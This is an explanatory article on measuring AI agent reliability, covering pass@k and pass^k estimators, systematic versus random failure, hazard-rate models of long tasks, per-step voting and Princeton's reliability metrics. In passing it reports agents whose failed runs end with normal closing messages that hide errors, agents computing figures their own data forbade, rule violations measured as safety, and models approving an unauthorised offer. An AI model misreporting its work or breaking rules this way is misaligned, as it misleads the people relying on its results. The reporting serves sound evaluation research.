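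Evaluators have to calculate pass^3 for each task before averaging. Cubing an average of 50% gives 12.5%, which is the right pass^3 for the erratic agent but far too low for the steady one.

For the same reason, pass^k describes repeated attempts at the same task. If either agent attempts three different tasks, chosen at random, once each, its chance of succeeding at all three is about 12.5%. A firm whose agent gets a fresh mix of jobs every day can estimate its chance of a day without failures from pass@1 alone, but it needs pass^k if the agent repeatedly does the same job.

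The two repeated-run measures were introduced for different kinds of work. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) for code generation, where a programmer can generate many versions of a short program, test them all and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where an agent deals with a customer once and the refund or booking it makes takes effect.

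### Estimating them from a few runs

Nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate all three measures from *c* successes in *n* runs:

pass@1 ≈ *c* / *n*

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and it is zero when *k* is larger than *n*. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. It requires at least *k* runs of each task.

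*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on eight of ten runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those runs leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives 16.8%.

The two answers differ because the combinatorial estimator draws eight different runs, so it can use each success only once. After it has drawn seven successes, only one remains among the last three runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the success rate to a power amounts to putting each run back before drawing the next. The same lucky run can then count several times, although running the agent again might have produced a failure.

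Ten runs are too few to support Agarwal and colleagues' reading of the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. The estimate would have been zero with seven successes, 20% with nine and 100% with ten. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so the true chance of eight straight successes could be anywhere from 0.3% to 63%.

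The combinatorial estimator is still the better choice for a whole suite because it is right on average. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, and testers repeat the ten-run test many times. The combinatorial estimates average 16.8%, the true value of pass^8. The simpler method's estimates average about 29%, because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. Over hundreds of tasks, the combinatorial estimator's errors mostly cancel out, but the simpler method's upward bias remains.

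Even with 16 runs, one failure can greatly change an agent's pass^8. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times with each of several simulated customers, who had different personalities. On a task about refund eligibility, its success rate ranged from 88% to 94%, while its pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. The lowest scores came from two failures and the highest from one, a difference too small to show that one personality is harder to deal with than another.

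Sometimes a user needs to know how reliable an agent is over more repetitions than the tester can run. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate how success rates are spread across the tasks in a benchmark, then calculate pass^k from that spread for any *k*. They tried this on 104 sets of results in which a model had answered each maths or science question 80 times. Their method missed the reference value of pass^60 by about 5 percentage points on average when using only ten of those runs per question, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They recommend the combinatorial estimator whenever there are at least *k* runs. Their data came from single questions, so the method still needs testing on agents.

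### Random and systematic failure

Thinkingbox, the suite of 507 business tasks with simulated customers, shows how much two agents with similar averages can differ. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times each on every task. The table shows how many tasks each of five models solved in none, some or all of its 20 runs.

| Model | pass@1 | Never | Sometimes | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
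| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are less than one point apart on pass@1. Kimi K3 has the highest pass@20 of all the models, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 is only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra has a pass@20 of 71.0% and a pass^20 of 46.9%. Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by the simpler method because the combinatorial estimate is zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes, so it can't distinguish between weak models. The share of tasks solved all 20 times is slightly lower than pass^20, at 13.4% for Kimi K3 and 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

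The same counts show how each agent's failures were distributed across tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed about 4,230 of its 10,140 runs, and 2,940 of those failures, or 70%, were on the 147 tasks it never solved. These failures are systematic, meaning that something about the task causes the agent to fail every time. Kimi K3 failed slightly more runs, but only 14% of its failures were on tasks it never solved. The rest were random, in the sense that it solved the same tasks on other runs. Each agent succeeded on roughly half its runs of the tasks it solved only sometimes. The agents differ mainly in how many such tasks they have.

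A trial run is therefore more informative for GPT-6 Astra. The counts imply that if it has solved a task once, it will solve it again at least 88% of the time. For Kimi K3, the lower bound is only 63%. A manager could try GPT-6 Astra on each kind of job, assign it the kinds it completes and give the rest to staff. The same trial would leave Kimi K3 with many jobs that it completed by chance and could fail next time.

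Twenty runs can't prove that an agent will always fail a task or always complete it. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would still fail all 20 about 36% of the time, and an agent with a 97% chance would complete all 20 more than half the time.

Some of the random failures may not be the agent's fault. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that they checked for another purpose, 63 ended in a technical error. If every run had that error rate, a perfect agent would still fail at least once on about 13% of tasks. The simulated customer also varies its wording between runs and sometimes makes things up. Two language models flagged an unsupported statement by the customer in about 10% of those conversations, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged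 statements. Real customers also misremember things, so a shop would want its agent to handle some of these false statements.

Systematic and random failures probably have different causes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely agents kept to the usual successful route through a task over three runs of each task. Their routes varied most on tasks with mixed results and least on tasks they always solved. Variation was in between on tasks they always failed, which suggests that agents often fail those by taking a similar wrong route each time. The differences are small, and three runs are few for sorting tasks into these groups. Still, the pattern supports treating constant failure as a limit of capability and mixed results as a lack of reliability.

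Training also seems to affect the two kinds of failure differently. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on similar business tasks, which raised its pass@1 on Thinkingbox from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the trained model's advantage over the original was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The training mostly made the model better at tasks it could already solve occasionally, and hardly increased the number of tasks it could solve at all. The success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

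### Are the runs independent?

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that runs of a task are independent and have the same chance of success. People often also assume that this chance is the same for all tasks of the same length, and METR's results can be used to test this stronger assumption.

If each run on a task near GPT-5's time horizon were a coin toss, all six runs would end the same way on only about 3% of these tasks. In METR's results, all of GPT-5's runs agreed on about two-thirds of them, succeeding on half of those and failing on the other half. Nguyen and Fithian also found more agreement than expected across all 26 models, with 83% of sets of runs unanimous instead of 60%.

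This rules out the idea that success depends only on a task's length and luck, but it doesn't show that one run influences another. Two tasks may each take a person two hours, yet GPT-5 may have a 98% chance of succeeding at one and a 2% chance at the other. Repeated runs at either task would nearly always have the same result, even if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each task its own difficulty. It also allows for an agent being unusually good or bad at a particular task, because the agent's general ability and the task's general difficulty don't fully predict how well the agent will do.

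The difference matters when estimating repeated success from a time horizon. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts (pass^6) about 33% of the time, compared with less than 2% if each attempt were a coin toss. It succeeded at least once in six attempts (pass@6) about 67% of the time, compared with 98% for coin tosses. Treating attempts as coin tosses therefore greatly underestimates how often the agent will repeat a success and overestimates how often retrying will fix a failure.

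Runs can also be linked in ways that would make the formulas invalid. For example, an outage can spoil a whole batch of runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two batches of repeated runs with the same Claude Sonnet set-up. Results varied between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks in one batch, and on 46% of the tasks in the other, which used 50 of the same tasks. Either those 50 tasks were unusually unpredictable, or something changed between the batches. Testers can reduce the risk of linked runs by spreading each task's runs over several days.

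In the same study's larger batch, the agent solved 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success, including the 12 that the agent failed at least once.

### Why the same agent gets different results

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines what causes random failures, using the OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

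Removing the randomness from a language model's output didn't consistently make agents more reliable. A model normally picks each token with some element of chance, but developers can make it always choose the most likely one. When the researchers did this with three open models, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still did worse on pass^3 than on pass@1. Small differences on the computer can still lead an agent to act differently, and an agent that always makes the most likely choice may be less able to recover. Making the agent follow a fixed plan written before it started didn't consistently help either.

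Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

Unclear instructions mattered more for GPT-5 and Claude. If a task can be read in several reasonable ways and the grader accepts only one, an agent may pass or fail depending on which reading it chooses. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make the requirements explicit. They also tried letting the agent retry up to five times, either telling it only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong. Finally, they added a plan drawn from the agent's earlier runs to the rewritten instructions, and revised the plan after further runs. The table shows pass^3 in each case.

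| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped about as much as five retries without an explanation, and writing a better request costs much less than running an agent up to six times. The gain may be smaller in practice, though, because the researchers used the grading program to decide what to clarify. Most people don't have one and may not notice that a request is ambiguous until they see the wrong result.

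A plan based on experience helped GPT-5 further but not Claude, whose pass^3 had dropped to 63.2% with the first version of the plan. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete because it tends to solve tasks by writing code, whose effects their system had trouble detecting. No remedy worked for every model or made any model dependable.

### When retries are a fair answer

Some people will object that pass^k is too strict. Programmers run their code, see it fail and fix it, and nobody calls them unreliable if the finished program works. An agent that needs three attempts may likewise be adequate if its user can tell good work from bad.

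The objection is right for some work. If a shop had a perfect check on Thinkingbox's tasks and could undo every failed attempt, Kimi K3 would complete 94% of them within 20 tries each, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. Without such a check, GPT-6 Astra would be the better choice for repeated work.

Retrying is less useful when the check makes mistakes. Suppose a check accepts all good work and 10% of bad work, and the agent tries again until something is accepted. If the agent gets a task right half the time, about 9% of the accepted results will be bad. If it gets the task right only 10% of the time, 47% will be. Retrying does the most harm on the hardest tasks because the check has more bad attempts to wrongly accept. In METR's study, code reviewers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed automated tests, so a check of this quality is plausible.

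Retrying also requires that a failed attempt be harmless. Every run in Thinkingbox starts from the original records, but in a real hotel a second attempt would start from the booking as the first one left it. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither its closing message nor its actions clearly showed that anything was wrong. A shop that relied on the agent to report its own failures would often not know when to retry.

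Retries can't fix systematic failures, even with a perfect check of each attempt. In the desktop experiments, the agent learned from the grader whether it had failed, yet six attempts raised GPT-5's success rate only from 58% to 64.5%. If its failures had been random, with the same chance on every task, six attempts would have raised the rate to more than 99%.

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can recognise a success, failures do no harm and extra attempts are cheap. Pass@1 is enough for a varied stream of jobs if staff will redo the failures. Pass^k is the most relevant measure for a job that an agent repeats unsupervised, and *k* should be the number of repetitions before anyone looks at the results. An agent that runs a payroll every week with a 99% chance of success each time has a 59% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. Developers should state *k* when they publish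 pass^k, because pass^3 and pass^20 scores are not comparable.

### Consistently wrong

An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. At certain points, the agent has to check whether its data can support the next calculation. For example, a factory can't meaningfully calculate how well its process meets a specification while the process is unstable. The agents correctly went on 92% of the time when the data could support the calculation, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when the data could not.

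Eighteen of the tasks required the agent to switch to a different analysis. In 234 first attempts, the agents completed the correct alternative only six times. In 216 attempts, they calculated the forbidden figure after their own charts had shown the process to be unstable. Only two of the 13 agents solved any of these tasks on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on two tasks.

pass^k isn't fooled by this, because it gives no credit for failing the same way every time. Someone who only compares runs with one another would be. If an agent returns the same figure three times, the agreement looks reassuring, but it is no evidence that the figure was worth calculating. Taking a majority vote has the same weakness. With three runs, voting raises an 80% success rate to about 90%, but it lowers a 30% success rate to about 22%, because the wrong answer usually wins. This assumes that the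 wrong answers agree with one another, which is most likely when the failure is systematic.

A high pass^k can still be misleading if the grader overlooks a mistake, because an agent can make the same one on all 20 runs. Someone should read a few of the successful runs before relying on such a score.

Systematic failures are easier to find than random ones, because a few runs are usually enough to reveal them. A manager can then keep the agent away from jobs where it fails, or change its instructions. For example, Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task. When GPT-6 Astra should have stopped or changed course, it made the correct decision 79% of the time, up from 23%. But when it should have carried on, it was correct only 67% of the time, down from 82%, so a manager who gave it that instruction would also have to retest it on work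 it used to finish.

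## How errors accumulate over long tasks

In the simplest model of a long task, the agent must get every step right, has the same accuracy *q* on each one, and is unaffected by what happened earlier. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *q*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000.

To find the longest task the agent can complete at a target success rate *p*, set *q*^*n* equal to *p* and take the logarithm of both sides:

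longest task in steps = ln(*p*) / ln(*q*)

| Accuracy per step | 50% target | 80% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When accuracy is high, ln(*q*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the longest task the agent can complete at a given success rate. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the longest task at a 50% target from 68 steps to 138. The same half-point improvement from 90% adds less than one step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

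### A constant hazard

Most real tasks don't come with a count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's results by using minutes of human time instead. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work, given none so far. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that each agent's hazard rate is constant, so that it is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute's worth of work as in the first. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, then for a task that takes a person time *t*:

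chance of success = (1/2)^(*t* / *h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Setting the chance of success to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*p*-horizon = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

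The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693 of it. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten again.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those times is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.32 predicted by his curve, given the noise. Ord's curve also fit METR's agent results about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, although Ord compared them without a formal statistical test.

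Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. The professionals METR timed had a success rate of about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate at 12 hours would have been below 0.5%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when he should square it.) People may be better than AI agents at fixing their mistakes. Or the weaker people may have failed even on short tasks, while the stronger ones kept the average up on long tasks.

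### What a 16-hour horizon implies at 99%

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The table shows what a horizon of exactly 16 hours would imply at higher success rates. The first logistic curve has a slope of 1.22, so that it passes through the same 50% and 80% points as the constant-hazard curve. The second has GPT-5's slope of 0.81.

| Curve | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
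|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 1 min 23 s |
| Logistic, same 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 22 min | 3 min 23 s |
| Logistic, GPT-5's slope | 2 h 53 min | 3 min 18 s | 11 s |

The first two curves agree exactly at 50% and 80%, but the logistic horizon is 1.6 times as long at 99% and 2.4 times as long at 99.9%. The slope matters even more, as the two logistic curves differ by less than a factor of two at 80%, but by a factor of nearly seven at 99% and about 18 at 99.9%. A manager who needs 99% success can't tell from a 16-hour horizon whether the agent can handle 20-minute tasks or only three-minute ones.

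Agents may not have a 99.9% horizon, because there may be no task short enough for them to complete 99.9% of the time. METR has noticed that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and one of the alternative curves it tried caps the success rate at 99.5%. METR based that cap partly on research suggesting that people fail one trivial task in every 100 to 200.

These stray failures also affect the horizons METR publishes. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The 50% horizon fell even though the results had only improved, because the fitted curve could be much steeper without those failures.

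METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. If they do, and the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon did. Six doublings would take around three and a half years at the original pace of seven months per doubling, or just under two years at the more recent pace of 3.6 months.

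### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In a post titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and patients survive:

chance of success = (1/2)^((*t* / *h*)^*κ*)

The hazard is constant if *κ* (kappa) is 1, rises with time if *κ* is above 1, as in an ageing machine, and falls if *κ* is below 1. The best-fitting *κ* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. A falling hazard predicts more success than a constant one on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones. For the 16-hour agent with GPT-5's 80% horizon, a Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half and a 99.9% horizon of three seconds. Fitting each curve freely to all of METR's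 data widens the gap at 99%, making the Weibull horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic one. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible and considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

A falling curve of this kind can appear even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, that rate would imply 34% success on two-hour tasks and 12% on four-hour ones. The actual rates would be 45% and 36%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would therefore show a falling hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

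*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, a logistic curve with slope *β* is compatible with any within-task *κ* of *β* or more. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 therefore doesn't show whether its hazard falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes as the agent works. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task, since both involve two hours of equally risky work. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a new one, so the agent should succeed in both short runs less often than in the long one. If the hazard rises, it should succeed in both short runs more often.

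Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer data. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the results did not point to a rising hazard for any of those ten. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites also found signs of a rising hazard in METR's results.

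Even this test assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao checked this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain was twice as long. The largest cause was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen.

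Zhao's experiments on arithmetic chains show that a longer task can be harder from early on, which would make METR's data look as if the hazard were rising within tasks. But these chains are far simpler than an agent's work, so the experiments can't show how often the assumption fails in METR's tasks.

The question matters to someone who watches only the first hour of a run. If the hazard falls within each task, the agent is less likely to fail in a later hour than in the first. If the hazard only appears to fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, a good first hour just suggests that the task is easy. A manager whose agent has done the same job a hundred times already knows how hard it is.

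### Repairing errors and repeating them

In all these models, an error ends the run, but agents often notice that a command has failed and try another. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do any damage, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to recover from errors can therefore extend the length of the tasks an agent can complete as much as making a tenth as many errors would.

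Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

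To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the record alone reduces accuracy. The more errors the record contained, the further accuracy fell. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. Very large models performed well with a long, correct record, but not with one full of errors.

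Self-conditioning lowers the success rate of tasks in which mistakes can be repaired, because after making an error, the agent is more likely to make another just when it has something to fix. It can't lower the success rate of tasks in which the first error is fatal, because the run has already failed.

Reasoning models from the same Qwen family did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because the models are trained to succeed rather than to produce likely-sounding text, or because they work through each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing old turns from the record helped the other models. Most current agents use reasoning models, so the effect may be smaller for them than in these experiments. However, Sinha and colleagues also found it in three benchmarks of more realistic agent tasks.

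Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. When the researchers asked for the sum of many words at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If every step were equally reliable, those lengths would correspond to 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. That difference of 0.04 percentage points, which hardly any ordinary test could detect, lets a model handle a task five times as long.

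### Success on longer agent tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how task duration affects agents doing more varied work. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of the estimated time a human would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table shows pass@1 in the simpler scaffold for some of the models.

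| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest, so a ranking on short tasks can mislead someone choosing an agent for long ones.

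The study defines its "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k runs, but plots it using pass@1, the average success rate on a single run. These averages still limit what pass^k can be. DeepSeek V3's pass^3 must lie between about 80% and 93% on the shortest tasks and between 51% and 80% on the longest, depending on whether its failures are random or systematic. METR's data allow a more direct estimate. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the task length, measured in human time, at which agents have an even chance of succeeding on all four of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, that would be just under seven hours.

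Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. For Qwen3 30B, they predict a success rate of 33% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes and observe 22.2%. But their prediction treats these tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, and they take humans at least six times as long. At six times the length, the predicted rate drops to 19%, slightly below the observed rate. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute a task takes a human, DeepSeek V3's result on the shortest tasks would imply a success rate of no more than 17% on the longest, but it scored 79.8%.

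How much agents' performance falls on longer tasks depends partly on the type of work. In software engineering, the average share of each task that agents completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A hazard rate per minute of human working time that holds for one kind of work can therefore be badly wrong for another.

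Early failures also became more common on longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part on 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent tends to persist in a mistake once it has made one. The pattern fits Zhao's explanation at least as well, since a long task may be harder from the start.

The second scaffold gave agents a notepad for recording what they had learned and showed it to them again on every turn. On tasks of more than half an hour, this scaffold made six of the ten models worse and helped none. The researchers attribute this to the extra steps and text. They also limited each run to 120,000 tokens of input, so a growing notepad may have pushed some long runs to that limit.

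### Voting on every step

Instead of making an agent more accurate, a developer can ask for each step several times and let the answers vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi in this way. Their system asked GPT-4.1 mini for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *q* and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins by a lead of *m* votes with probability

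1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*) / *q*)^*m*)

With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of completing the puzzle without voting is effectively zero. Accepting a move only once it leads by three votes cuts the error rate to one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of getting every move right. With 99% accuracy, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

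The formula assumes that errors are independent. To make errors less correlated, the system threw out answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which tended to come from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. As with any majority vote, the method would fail on a move where the model usually gave the same wrong answer.

Few jobs are as easy to divide as this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues gave every call the method for solving it, so the model never had to decide what kind of step came next. Each call also needed only the positions of the disks and which one had just moved. Debugging, METR's example of a long task, doesn't divide this way because often nobody can list the remaining steps until the next test has run.

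Counting votes is difficult too, because two good repairs to a program, or two good paragraphs, are rarely identical in the way that two correct moves of a disk are. Another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model could make errors too. On questions of judgment, the voters may also make the same mistake, like the models that approved the television station's unauthorised offer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems people can break down into steps this small.

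Larger pieces are more practical, but splitting a task doesn't help much by itself. DeepSeek V3 succeeds on 92.9% of short tasks and 79.8% of the longest ones. If a long task is split into four short ones that must all succeed, the success rate is only 74%, not the 92.9% that Khanal and colleagues suggest splitting could achieve. If someone checks each piece and has the agent retry any failed piece once, the rate rises to 98%, provided that the failures are random and the check is accurate.

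Restarting from a checked result can also lower an agent's error rate. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to the level of a short chain.

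## Robustness and predictable failure

Testers who run an agent 20 times on one task usually keep the request, the tools and the data the same. A refund agent could pass all 20 runs and still fail when a customer types "plz cancel my order", or when the shop's software changes its date format. Even when conditions stay the same, pass^k measures only how often an agent fails, not whether it warned anyone that it was unsure or whether the failure was as minor as a misspelled name or as serious as a payment to a stranger.

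Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure all of this by splitting their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The table gives the range of scores for the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its results.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on every run of a task | 0.55–0.87 |
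| Consistency | Action types | Same mix of actions across runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | Same sequence of actions across runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats and names change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
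| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

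### How the Princeton tests work

The researchers ran each agent five times on every task from two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline section of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because another team had found errors in the rest.

Outcome consistency depends on *p̂*, the share of runs on which the agent solved a task:

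outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency. A task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one solved in three of five scores 0.04. An agent can get a high score by failing the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest. Using only five runs also slightly overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because its success rate over five runs would differ from 50% by chance.

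Rabanser and colleagues' first formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results. In a blog post about the preprint, they reported a range of 30% to 75%. They corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake, and the range on the tracker is now 55% to 87%. Part of the increase may come from newer models and repairs to the scaffold.

To test robustness, the researchers change one thing, run the tasks again and divide the new accuracy by the old one, capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. For the environment test, they rename data fields and change formats, so a flight time of 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrites each request in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the fault test, software makes tools time out or return errors.

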